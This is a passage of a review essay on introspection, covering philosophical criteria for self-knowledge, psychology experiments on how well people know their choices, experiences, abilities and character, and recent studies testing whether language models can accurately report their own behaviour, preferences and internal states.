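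Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, requires an introspective report to be grounded as well as accurate. A grounded report causally depends on the state it describes, so a different state would have led to a different report. A model that describes itself as a transformer, the usual design for language models, is right, but it may say so only because its makers trained it to. The most direct test is to change the state and see whether the report changes. Lindsey does this by adding a pattern of activity associated with a concept to a model's internal activity while it runs.

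Paul's reports are not grounded, since he would say he was not anxious whatever he felt. But some ungrounded beliefs are reliable. A man knows he has a liver because he has learnt that people do, and he would believe it even if he did not have one.

Even when a state varies, a report can match it without depending on it. Suppose Nina is nearly always anxious on the day before an exam and hardly ever otherwise. She could check her calendar and correctly report whether she was anxious almost every time. But if she took a pill that calmed her, she would wrongly conclude from the calendar that she was anxious. Grounding is therefore not strictly necessary for reliability under normal conditions, but it protects reliability when conditions change.

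### Does the agent have an advantage over others?

Philosophers have often held that people have privileged access to their own minds, meaning that they can know their own minds in a way others cannot. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which a person can notice without observing her own behaviour. Comşa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, adopt a "lightweight" conception of introspection that does not require such access. For them, it is enough that the internal state produces an accurate report through a suitable causal process.

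Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this would include a man who learns he has a fever by reading a thermometer. Someone took his temperature while he slept and showed him the result when he woke. His fever caused the reading, and the reading caused his report, but anyone in the room could have read the thermometer just as well.

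One proposal is that a system introspects only if its way of learning about its internal states is more reliable than any method an outsider without special knowledge could use with the same amount of computation or less. The limit on computation is needed because an outsider with enough computing power might work out the states by examining the system in detail. Only the amount of calculation matters, so the speed of the outsider's computer makes no difference. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) suggests looking for such an advantage by training a different model to predict the responses of the model being tested.

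Privileged access is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability, because it only compares how accurately an agent judges its own states with how accurately others can judge them. Suppose Nina judges her own anxiety correctly 85 per cent of the time, and her sister, who watches her face, judges it correctly 75 per cent of the time. If her sister buys a wristband that is right 90 per cent of the time, Nina loses her privileged access but remains just as reliable. An agent that was right 60 per cent of the time would have privileged access if nobody else could do better than 55 per cent, but we would be unwise to rely on what it said.

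Privileged access matters because an agent with no advantage over observers can tell them nothing about its states that they could not find out as easily themselves.

### Does the agent represent the state as its own?

Lindsey also requires the model to have an internal representation of the state it reports, such as a representation of "a thought about love". He illustrates why with a model that someone has stimulated to say "love". When asked what it is thinking about, the model begins "I am thinking about", and the stimulation then makes it add "love". The report is accurate and grounded, but the model may have represented nothing about its own state before it finished the sentence. Lindsey acknowledges that his experiments do not directly show the representation he requires.

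Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, make a similar demand and argue that privileged access does not meet it. Everything a language model does uses its internal states. It draws on internal representations of a film review to decide whether the review is favourable, for example, but nobody calls that introspection. Singh and colleagues compare introspection with reflection, a feature of some computer programs. A reflective program uses the values in its memory, as any program does, but it can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on those descriptions.

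Singh and colleagues also imagine a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an internal quantity exceeds a threshold. Such a rule could detect alterations reliably without monitoring the system's state as such. Its reports might be identical to those of a system that did monitor itself, so they think accuracy alone cannot show whether a system monitors itself. Researchers would also need tests on which the two mechanisms gave different results and, eventually, evidence about how the model works inside.

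This condition requires an agent to have a belief about itself. To know that it is anxious, for example, it must represent the anxiety as its own. A smoke alarm is reliable about smoke but presumably knows nothing, and the man reading his own anonymous medical file did not know that the illness was his. The belief need not come from a special mechanism that inspects one's internal states. Singh and colleagues require such a mechanism only for introspection in a strong sense, and they note that other philosophers think people know their own minds by the same kind of inference they use to understand others.

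Olga may say she is "90 per cent" confident simply because the question is about Europe, and a teacher who knew what she had studied could have made the same prediction. She knows a good deal about which of her answers are right, but her excellent score doesn't show that she has privileged access to her own thoughts or a mechanism for inspecting them.

### Learning about oneself from the outside

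Lindsey also excludes reports that a model could infer from its own earlier outputs. For instance, if someone makes a model obsessed with a subject, it may recognise the obsession after reading a few of its own sentences. He calls this useful but not introspection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on introspection similarly excludes any process that people can use in much the same way to learn about other minds.

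A man who notices that he has snapped at two colleagues and read the same email four times may conclude that he is anxious. He would conclude the same about a colleague who behaved that way, so he is not introspecting. But his belief still depends on his anxiety, which caused the behaviour he noticed, and he will usually be right if these signs usually accompany anxiety in him. Gilbert Ryle thought that any difference between knowing oneself and knowing others was one of degree, and came from always being there to observe one's own behaviour.

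Inference of this kind misses feelings that have no effect on what the man does, and it may come too late, when he has already offended both colleagues. But for many abilities there is no better method. Augustine's friend Simplicius could discover that he was able to recite Cicero backwards only by trying it, not by looking inward.

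## What do people know reliably about themselves?

Psychologists have tested people on why they preferred one pair of stockings to another, what was in their minds when a beeper sounded, whether they would remember a word, and how intelligent they are. Accuracy ranges from nearly perfect to no better than chance, depending on what the question is about, when someone asks it, and what information the person has to answer it.

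### Why we choose what we choose

According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, psychologists gave up pure introspection as a method in the 1920s, and distrust of it resurfaced half a century later with *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). The paper argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices.

In one study, presented to passers-by as a consumer survey, 52 people compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was of the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned the position of the stockings when explaining their choice. When the interviewer asked whether it had influenced them, nearly everyone said no, and most seemed to find the question strange.

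People also reported influences that did not exist. The researchers gave 152 students a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some students read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to how moved they were, but 86 per cent of those who read it said it had made the scene more moving. Students who had not read it predicted much the same.

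That agreement supports Nisbett and Wilson's explanation. They think that people who are asked what caused a response rely on general ideas about causes, such as the idea that vivid details move readers. These ideas give the right answer when the real cause is obvious and plausible. A man who says he jumped because of a loud bang is probably right, but anyone who heard the bang and saw him jump could give the same explanation.

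Nisbett and Wilson's experiments have some weaknesses as evidence about people in general. They admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they add that their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than their subjects'. Most of the experiments also compare groups, which makes it hard to tell which individuals were mistaken. In one, 81 male students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean–moon", which was expected to make them answer "Tide" when later asked to name a detergent. Across eight such tests, the word pairs raised the frequency of the expected answer from 10 to 20 per cent. The students hardly ever mentioned the word pairs, and gave reasons such as "My mother uses Tide." But about half of those who gave the expected answer would presumably have given it anyway, so a student who mentioned his mother may have been right.

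*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) raises a different objection. It argues that the stockings study tests whether people know what caused their decision process, not whether they know the process itself, and that sceptics confuse the two. A shopper may correctly report that she chose the right-hand pair because it seemed better made, without knowing that its position made it seem so. Her self-knowledge would then be accurate but shallow. The study cannot show whether this happened, because she might equally have made up the reason when the interviewer asked.

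According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wilson wrote in 2002 that people have privileged access to the causes of their responses when those causes are conscious, and that his 1977 argument was wrong about such cases.

### Choice blindness

Johansson, Hall and colleagues found a way to catch people giving false explanations for their choices (*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, 2005). They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand people the photograph they had rejected, then asked them why they had chosen it.

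People noticed the switched photograph at once in only 46 of 354 cases, or 13 per cent. Counting every later sign of detection raised the figure to no more than 26 per cent. Some people justified their choice with a feature that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. Independent raters found these explanations just as detailed, emotional and confident as those for unswitched photographs. A few people described the face they had originally chosen, praising her smile when the woman in the photograph they were holding looked solemn.

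Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) presented this method in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* as a way to revive Nisbett and Wilson's research, which they said nobody was continuing. The group later switched jams that people had just tasted and teas they had just smelled, and people again detected no more than about a third of the switches.

Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), however, found in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* that many people notice a switch and keep quiet about it. Johansson had told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews after the experiment ruled this out, and *Choice blindness in financial decision making* cites later work in which the effect persisted after researchers had allowed for attention, engagement and social pressure. In Grassi and colleagues' first experiment, 41 people chose between colour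 photographs on a computer, which switched eight of their choices. They reported 56 per cent of the switches at the time. Afterwards, the researchers explained the trick, showed them all 30 pairs and asked which ones the computer had switched. They picked out more than 80 per cent of the switches they had not reported, and on average wrongly picked fewer than one other pair each.

Ten of the 41 had said nothing during the experiment. Nine of the ten explained that they had thought the wrong pictures were part of it, and eight said they had made up reasons for the pictures they were shown. So a person who gives a false explanation of her choice may know that it is false.

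The case for silent detection is weaker with black-and-white faces, which are closer to the original experiment. The 23 people in this second experiment reported 60 per cent of the switches at the time, but later identified only 29 per cent of the ones they had not reported. Some of those may have been lucky guesses, since people also picked out 9 per cent of the pairs that the computer had not switched. Their pupils widened at switched faces whether or not they reported the switch. Grassi and colleagues take this as a sign that people noticed even the switches they didn't report, though pupils might also respond to something a person has not consciously noticed. They add that their results may not fully apply to experiments with conjuring tricks, where people have more reason to doubt their own memory than to suspect a computer fault.

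The French philosopher Claire Petitmengin suspected that people could do better with help. In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment with faces, but for some choices an expert guided participants in describing how they had chosen. They report that with this help people detected the switch in 80 per cent of cases, compared with about 20 per cent in the original experiment. They conclude that people are usually unaware of how they decide but can become aware of it through specific mental acts.

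The guidance clearly helped people know what they had chosen, but it may not have helped them know why. Spending several minutes recalling a choice would probably improve anyone's memory of the chosen face, and that would be enough to detect the switch. Bitbol and Petitmengin (2013), in *On the possibility and reality of introspection*, make the more modest point that we can learn something from a person's report even if it is flawed as an exhaustive account of her mental processes. This seems right whether or not the guidance helped people know why they chose as they did.

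### How we weigh our reasons

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) compared people's explanations with a pattern of choices instead of a single one. Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films to watch. Each option had nine attributes, such as a home's size, the quality of its kitchen and the traffic nearby. Afterwards, participants said how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers then calculated which weights best explained the participants' choices.

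The correlation between the two sets of weights, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship, averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. Many participants had considered only one attribute, which is easy to report, but without them the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Participants knew less about whether they had weighed everything or used certain shortcuts. Between 35 and 47 per cent described their method correctly, compared with about 17 per cent for random guessing.

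The researchers also showed each participant's choices to another person and paid these observers according to how accurately they judged the weights. The observers' judgments correlated less strongly with the weights, averaging about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films. Participants therefore knew something about their own choices that the observers could not work out from the same evidence.

The conditions favoured accurate reports, because participants knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they chose, and the influences on their choices were nine attributes listed in front of them rather than something as unlikely as a position on a table. Nisbett and Wilson had predicted that people would report obvious and plausible causes accurately, but they thought people did so by using general ideas that observers share. The observers' lower scores count against this explanation.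 The results also surprised 147 decision scientists, who had predicted an average correlation of 0.44 for homes.

Individual participants' accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. None of the questionnaires and tests that Morris and colleagues gave them reliably predicted who would do well, and people who described themselves as insightful were no more accurate than others.

### What we are experiencing now

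A person may not know why she prefers one film to another. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in "The Unreliability of Naive Introspection" (2008) that people are often wrong even about what they are seeing or feeling at the moment. One of his examples is that many people overestimate how much of the scene in front of them they see clearly. Someone who looks straight ahead while slowly moving a playing card in from the side will find that she can't identify the card until it is close to the centre of her view.

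People who try this often change their minds about how much they see clearly, so they must have been wrong at least once. Schwitzgebel suspects that we tend to judge our experience by judging the world. For example, we may assume that our whole view of a room is sharp because the objects in it are sharply defined.

Schwitzgebel also repeated a 1942 survey in which 71 per cent of 277 American students said they rarely or never saw colours in their dreams. Of the 124 students he asked in 2001, only 18 per cent said so. Unless dreams had changed, at least one of these groups was badly mistaken. Black-and-white films may have influenced what people in 1942 thought their dreams were like. However, the students were generalising about experiences they remembered poorly, so the survey is weak evidence of how well people can describe an experience while they are having it.

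The psychologist Russell Hurlburt agrees that people's generalisations about their experience are untrustworthy, but thinks they can learn to describe single moments well. In his method, Descriptive Experience Sampling, a volunteer carries a beeper that sounds at random. She notes whatever was in her experience just before the beep, and within a day an interviewer questions her closely about it. *The phenomena of inner experience* (Heavey and Hurlburt, 2008) reports on ten such moments from each of 30 students. Inner speech occurred in 26 per cent of the moments and mental images in 34 per cent, with large differences between students.

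In 2007, Hurlburt and Schwitzgebel published a book about a volunteer they called Melanie. They went through her reports of her experience with her and argued over how far to believe them. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that at the end Hurlburt was still optimistic about such reports and Schwitzgebel still sceptical. They could not settle the matter from Melanie's reports because they had no independent measure of her experience to check them against.

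Hurlburt, Heavey and colleagues compared beeper interviews with questionnaires about the same kinds of experience in *Measuring the Frequency of Inner-Experience Characteristics* (2022). In three studies, the questionnaires gave much higher frequencies. For instance, someone might say on a questionnaire that she talks to herself most of the time, but report inner speech at only a few of her beeps. The two methods can't both be right, and the beeper interviews are probably closer to the truth because volunteers describe a moment that has only just passed instead of estimating an average. Even a careful interviewer could still lead a volunteer astray, though.

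### Whether our answers are right

People's confidence in their answers is easier to check, because researchers know which answers are right. In *Relating Introspective Accuracy to Individual Differences in Brain Structure*, Fleming, Weil and colleagues (2010) gave 32 people a simple visual task and adjusted its difficulty until each person was right about 71 per cent of the time. Everyone did equally well, but some people's confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones much better than others' did. Scores of this kind can vary a good deal from day to day, so these differences call for caution.

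When a person makes a judgement can matter more than who makes it. Nelson and Dunlosky (1991) asked students to learn pairs of words and predict whether they would later remember the second word when they saw the first. The students made some predictions immediately after studying a pair and others after a short delay, with only the first word in front of them. Accuracy was measured by gamma, which is 1 if a person always gives higher predictions to the words she later remembers and 0 if her predictions are no guide. Gamma was 0.38 for immediate predictions and 0.90 for delayed ones. When a student had given different predictions for two words and later remembered only one of them, the remembered word had the higher prediction about 69 per cent of the time if the predictions were immediate and 95 per cent if they were delayed.

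The feeling "I shall remember this", which Augustine warned against, is much more trustworthy after a brief test. A student who predicts whether she will remember a word immediately after studying it still has it in mind, so it seems easy to remember. After a delay, she probably tries to recall the word and bases her prediction on whether she succeeds. Part of the improvement in accuracy may come from the attempt itself, because successfully recalling a word makes it easier to recall again.

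Wixted and Wells (2017), in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, reviewed more than thirty years of research and found that witnesses who are highly confident when they identify a suspect are very accurate if the line-up is fair, the officer in charge doesn't influence them, and they state their confidence immediately, at the first test of their memory. Confidence expressed months later in court is a much poorer guide to accuracy, since by then other people may have told the witness that she picked the right man.

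### What we are good at

*Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (Zell and Krizan, 2014) combined 22 meta-analyses of studies that compared people's ratings of their own ability with test scores, grades or supervisors' assessments. The areas studied included intelligence, languages, medicine and sport. The average correlation was 0.29, and individual meta-analyses ranged from 0.09 to 0.63.

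If self-ratings and abilities both follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.29 means that, of two people picked at random, the one who rates herself higher is actually better about 59 per cent of the time. Self-ratings were more accurate for specific skills than for broad abilities, and for tasks that were familiar, simple and objectively scored. People are therefore likely to judge their free throws more accurately than their athletic talent.

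These correlations may make people look more ignorant of themselves than they are. A runner has to know how fast other people run, as well as how fast she runs, to rate her ability as "above average". She might know her time for ten kilometres to within a minute and still misjudge whether it is good for her age. Errors in the tests and differences in how people use rating scales also lower the correlations.

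Psychologists have often claimed that the least able people know least about their ability, which they call the Dunning–Kruger effect. Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact*, tested this on 929 people who rated their own intelligence and took an intelligence test. Low scorers' self-ratings were no more scattered around the general trend than high scorers'. The usual way of showing the effect is misleading because most people rate themselves above average, and because people with extremely low scores tend to have less extreme self-ratings whenever scores and self-ratings are imperfectly related. The effect may still exist for some skills, but it is probably smaller than earlier studies suggested.

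### What we are like

In *Who knows what about a person?*, Vazire (2010) asked whether people know their own character better than others do. The 165 participants rated themselves, and four friends and up to four strangers also rated each participant. Vazire then gave the participants behavioural tests, including intelligence tests, to see whose ratings best predicted the results.

Participants were the best judges of traits related to anxiety and emotional stability. Their friends were the best judges of traits related to intellect, such as intelligence and creativity. Participants, friends and strangers judged traits related to extraversion, such as talkativeness, about equally well.

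Vazire had predicted this pattern from how easily others can observe each trait and how much it matters to self-esteem. People can feel anxious without showing it, so they have evidence that their friends lack. Most people would like to be intelligent, and this distorts their view of their own intelligence more than it distorts their friends' view of it. Anyone can hear whether a person talks a lot, and talkativeness matters less to that person's self-esteem.

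*Do People Know What They're Like in the Moment?* (Sun and Vazire, 2019) examined whether people notice changes in their own behaviour during the day. About 250 people wore an audio recorder and rated their own behaviour several times a day, and observers later rated them from the recordings. People could tell when they were being more outgoing or hard-working than usual, but there was less evidence that they could tell when they were being kind or rude. This fits the earlier result about intelligence, since few people like to think of themselves as rude.

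### Interpretation or inner monitoring?

In the National Humanities Center's *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive* (2011), the philosopher Peter Carruthers says he thinks that we learn about our own thoughts mostly by interpretation. On his account, a man works out what he thinks in much the same way that his wife works out what he thinks, but he has some evidence that she lacks, such as his inner speech and mental images. If he pictures a quarrel with his brother and says to himself "not this year", he takes this to mean that he has decided not to visit at Christmas, too quickly to notice that he has interpreted anything.

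Other philosophers believe the mind has a dedicated process for monitoring itself. Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich, for example, propose a mechanism that takes a belief such as "it is raining" and produces the belief "I believe that it is raining". They think people use a separate capacity to explain and predict behaviour, including their own.

Both theories can explain people's mistakes about the causes of their choices, although Carruthers's supporters sometimes cite these mistakes as evidence for his. Nichols and Stich's mechanism detects beliefs and desires but not what caused them, so they would also expect people to guess at causes. Both theories can also explain the advantage that Morris's participants had over observers. It could come from a monitoring mechanism or from a participant's memory of thinking "that kitchen is awful", which is the kind of private evidence that Carruthers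 allows.

Carruthers gets better support from experiments on people whose brain hemispheres had been surgically separated to treat epilepsy. In one case, researchers showed a snowy scene to a patient's right hemisphere and a chicken's claw to his left hemisphere, which controlled his speech. He then chose from a set of pictures, picking a shovel with his left hand, to go with the snow, and a chicken with his right. Asked why, he said without hesitation that he needed the shovel to clean out the chicken shed. He had interpreted his own behaviour and seemed unaware of having done so. The case shows that people can mistake interpretation for direct knowledge, but not that they always interpret, since his left hemisphere had no way to monitor what the right had seen.

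The theories make different predictions about people who have trouble understanding other minds. If we use the same ability to understand ourselves, these people should also know less about their own minds, whereas a separate mechanism for monitoring ourselves could still work normally. Nicholson, Williams and colleagues (2021), a group that includes Carruthers, tested this in *Linking metacognition and mindreading*. Autistic children and teenagers, who on average find it harder to read other minds, were also less accurate than others when they explicitly judged their own performance. In another experiment, adults judged their own performance less accurately while also doing a task that required thinking about other people's minds. Both results suggest that judging ourselves and understanding other minds share resources, as Carruthers would expect.

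Studies of brain damage suggest that people have some specialised systems for monitoring their own answers. Fleming, Ryu and colleagues (2014) tested seven patients with damage to the front of the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead. The patients did as well as other people on a visual task and a memory task. But their efficiency at judging their own answers, on a scale where an ideal judge scores 1, was low on the visual task (between 0.28 and 0.64) and normal on the memory task (between 0.78 and 1.29). A general loss of the ability to interpret themselves should have affected both tasks. If these results hold in larger groups, people have more than one system for monitoring their answers. However, the patients judged whether they were right, not what they believed or wanted, so Carruthers could accept such systems and still hold that people work out their own beliefs by interpreting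 themselves.

Interpretation therefore seems to be the better explanation of what people say about their reasons, abilities and character. Their confidence in a particular answer, however, depends partly on specialised monitoring. How people know their own beliefs is still an open question.

| Kind of self-knowledge | Best evidence | How reliable | Under what conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden causes of a choice | Nisbett and Wilson | Poor | Better when the cause is obvious and plausible |
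| Weight given to different considerations | Morris and colleagues | Good on average, with large differences between people | Repeated choices, listed attributes, attention to how one chooses |
| What one has just chosen | Johansson and colleagues; Grassi and colleagues | Disputed for faces, good for distinctive pictures | Memorable options; people may notice a switch without saying so |
| Current experience | Schwitzgebel; Hurlburt | Uncertain, because independent checks are scarce | Probably better for a single recent moment than for generalisations |
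| Whether an answer is right or a memory will last | Nelson and Dunlosky; Wixted and Wells | Moderate to very good | Best after an attempt to remember, and before other people influence one's confidence |
| Abilities | Zell and Krizan | Modest (average correlation 0.29) | Better for specific skills and familiar, simple tasks |
| Character | Vazire | Better than friends' judgement for anxiety, worse for intellect | Best when the trait is hard for others to see and matters little to self-esteem |

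## What do language models know reliably about themselves?

Language models' reports about themselves are easier to test than a person's report that she is anxious, because researchers can inspect a model's internal states directly. A model breaks text into short pieces called tokens and processes them in a series of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token, called activations, which hold information the model has worked out so far. Researchers can record the activations, alter some of them, and ask the same question again with everything else unchanged. They can therefore check whether a report is accurate and whether it depends on the state it describes.

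Early work tested whether models can judge their own answers. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues, concluded that they mostly can. But a model could do well at this by telling easy questions from hard ones, as Olga may have done with her European capitals. In later experiments, researchers therefore ask models about themselves: what they will do, what guides their choices, and what state they are in.

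### Predicting its own behaviour

In *Looking Inward* (2025), Felix Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour, and trained a second model on records of the first one's behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second did, so it seems to have had some information the second lacked.

Singh and colleagues accept that this is privileged access but point out, as Binder's group did, that the model may simply be simulating itself. If someone asks a woman how she would finish a sentence, she can finish it in her head and report the result. This is a reliable way to find out, but it doesn't require her to inspect the process that produced the words.

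Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald (2025) found no such advantage for judgements of grammar. A model's answers about sentences predicted the probabilities it gave those sentences no better than a similar model's answers did. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, note that the models that showed no advantage were fairly small.

Binder's models had special training in self-prediction. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, tested models without it, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 3 Flash. They set four tasks, and did not let the models reason in writing before making a prediction:

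- predict a particular word, from the first to the tenth, of the answer it would give to a prompt;
- predict what it would choose in an ethical dilemma after reasoning at length;
- work out which of five wordings of a question had led to an answer it had given;
- guess a secret word from ten clues written by another copy of itself.

On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021, meaning a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in fifty). That figure combines all the tasks, and some of them are weak tests of self-knowledge. For example, every model scored above 90 per cent on the secret words, but two copies of a model share the same associations, so they may do well on this task without knowing much about themselves.

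The word task is a better test because the model has to predict something specific that it has not yet written. The models were right 38 to 60 per cent of the time.

The results on dilemmas are harder to interpret. When Naphade and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to predict its considered choice, its predictions were closer to that choice than its immediate answers were. They looked for the cause in a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, and found that asking for a prediction made it spread its attention more widely over the text. They suggest that this makes the model analyze the dilemma more carefully. If so, the model may have predicted its choice better because it thought harder about the dilemma rather than about itself.

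### Preferences learned in training

Models can also describe some of their dispositions. Lederman and Mahowald cite work by Jan Betley and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned finished models (trained them further on a narrow set of examples) to make risky decisions. When asked, the models could describe this tendency.

A description like that might come from general knowledge about what usually goes together. Dillon Plunkett and colleagues (2025) prevented this by giving models random preferences. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) used the same design with 100 fictitious customers. One customer, Gregor Samsa, is choosing a washing machine. The researchers give him a random weight for each of five attributes, such as noise and price, and train the model to make the choices that follow from those weights. The weights themselves never appear in the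 training. In a separate conversation, the researchers then ask the model how much each attribute matters to Gregor.

Atkinson and colleagues compared these reports with the weights that best explained the model's own choices, much as Morris and colleagues had done with people choosing homes. In Qwen3-32B, good choices came long before good reports:

| Point in training | Correlation of choices with Gregor's weights | Correlation of reports with choices |
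|---|---|---|
| Step 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Step 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

So the model had preferences before it could describe them, and it became able to describe them without being trained to. Smaller Qwen3 models learnt to choose about as well but never learnt to report the random weights. Two of them tended to report the opposite of what guided their choices. Gemma-4 31B also learnt to report its weights well, but the smaller Gemma-4 model did not.

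Although the question is about what Gregor would want, an accurate report also describes what guides the model's choices, because Gregor has no preferences apart from the choices that the model learnt to make for him. The report need not describe those choices as the model's own. Singh and colleagues add that such reports may draw on stored knowledge instead of monitoring a choice as the model makes it. A man who says he always buys the cheapest wine may also be drawing on stored knowledge.

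To test whether the reports are grounded, Atkinson and colleagues trained 32 pairs of models, each pair on the choices of one new character. Both models in a pair chose well, but only one reported accurately. For each model, they estimated how much each part of the newly trained material contributed to the model's choices and how much it contributed to its reports. They then compared the two patterns on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others.

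In the inaccurate models, the parts that mattered most for choosing came about eleven layers later than those that mattered most for reporting, while in the accurate models both were in the same layer. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a model can put a preference into words only if it stores the preference early enough for its existing language machinery to use. An experiment with the 14-billion-parameter model, which normally reports badly, supports this explanation. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers, which forced it to store the preferences early, its reports improved markedly.

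This is good evidence of grounding, though with a similarity of 0.34, choosing and reporting may still differ a lot. The method might also help where nobody can check a report against behaviour, but so far it has only distinguished models that the researchers deliberately trained to differ.

### Reports of ordinary states

A model's activations change with every token, unlike a preference, which can last as long as the model does. Li Ji-An and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can report on their activations. They gave a model short descriptions of actions, some of them unethical, and calculated a label for each one from the model's activations as it read. After seeing some labelled examples, the model predicted the labels of new descriptions much more accurately than chance.

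Singh and colleagues repeated the test with Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and found that passing it doesn't require access to activations. In one version, a simple classifier given only the words, before the model had processed them, did as well as the model or better. In another, the labels reflected whether an action was unethical, which the model could infer from the text. When the researchers made the labels arbitrary, so that the meaning of the text no longer predicted them, accuracy fell almost to what a model would get by always guessing the more common label.

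They found the same problem in an experiment by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026) on conflicts between what a model has learnt and what its prompt claims, for example that the capital of France is Rome. The model had to predict the internal strength of each competing belief, choosing from three categories. Llama 3 70B was right 46 per cent of the time for the learnt belief and 54 per cent for the false one. A classifier given only two words, "France" and "Rome" in this example, scored 50 and 55 per cent.

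These controls show that a model could pass the tests without privileged access, but they don't show that it lacks such access. The tests with arbitrary labels also require more than ordinary self-knowledge does. A person can tell that she is hungry without being able to report the combined activity of a random set of her neurons.

Models' reports of their own temperature, a setting that controls how random their word choices are, failed a similar comparison. *In-Context Neurofeedback* describes a finding by Song, Lederman and colleagues that a model usually reported a high temperature after being asked to write a "crazy" sentence, whatever the real setting was. A different model that read the same text could judge the temperature just as well.

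People also ask models to rate their moods, and sometimes use the ratings to assess the models' welfare. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, checked such ratings in eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. For each model, they built probes for happiness, interest, focus and impulsiveness. A probe is a simple formula that calculates a score from a model's activations. When they changed the activations to raise a probe's score, the model's writing usually seemed happier, more interested and so on to an independent judge, so the probes measured something relevant, whether or not the models felt anything. They then held 100 conversations with each model and asked for a rating from 0 to 9 at every turn.

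The ratings were weak evidence of the model's state before the question. Even where ratings and probe readings were clearly correlated, the probe explained only 2.0 per cent of the variation in ratings when the researchers read it before asking, compared with 13.6 per cent when they read it just afterwards. Asking the question changed the probe scores substantially, and a question about the length of the last answer changed them just as much. In 23 of 32 comparisons, the rating correlated more closely with the probe for a different mood than with the probe for the mood being rated.

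Yet when Martorell and Bianchi pushed a model's activations towards happiness or interest, its rating of that state usually rose. So a rating can depend on a model's internal state and still be a poor measure of the state the questioner wanted to know about. Larger models did no better than small ones.

### Injected concepts

A model might guess its internal state from the text. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, avoids this problem by changing the state without changing the text. To find the activation pattern for a concept such as bread, he records a model's activations after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracts its average activations after similar requests about other things. He then tells the model that he may inject a thought into its activations, adds the pattern in some trials, and asks whether the model detects an injected thought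 and what it is about.

A trial counted as a success only if the model said yes before mentioning the concept and then named it correctly. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding in about 20 per cent of trials with the concept injected at the best strength and layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials without an injection, neither model reported one.

A "yes" from such a model is therefore much more reliable than a "no". Suppose the model detects only 20 per cent of injections and never raises a false alarm. In 200 trials, half of them with an injection, it answers yes 20 times and is always right. It answers no 180 times and is right 100 times, or 56 per cent, which is little better than chance.

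Lindsey ruled out some simple explanations. An injection might make a model answer yes to everything, but it did not make Opus 4.1 answer yes more often to unrelated questions whose answer was no. A model injected with the concept of bread might also answer yes so that it could talk about bread. But Opus 4.1 still detected 18 per cent of injections when Lindsey invited it to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing.

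Models usually failed to notice weak injections, while strong ones took over their answers. A model with an injected concept of vegetables, for example, said that fruit and vegetables were good for it. After one injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything but added that the ocean was calm. Detection also depended on explaining the experiment to the model. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual without this explanation, only 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injected concept.

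Another of his experiments resembles the one in which people defended photographs they had not chosen. Lindsey put the word "bread" into the model's own answer, where it made no sense, and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually said that it was an accident. But if he had also injected the concept of bread earlier in the conversation, the model was more likely to accept the word as intended. It was apparently using its earlier activations, as well as the text, to judge what it had meant.

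### Knowing that something is wrong but not what

Lederman and Mahowald repeated the injection experiment with 821 concepts in two large models with public weights, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither model raised a false alarm, in 30 trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama. Excluding garbled and irrelevant answers, Qwen detected up to 54 per cent of injections and Llama up to 32 per cent, depending on the layer. But Qwen named the right concept in at most 14 per cent of trials, and Llama in at most 13 per cent.

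Qwen's and Llama's wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concept. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 75 per cent were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect a disturbance but not its content. They think a model that does name the right concept does so because the injection pushes it to talk about that concept anyway.

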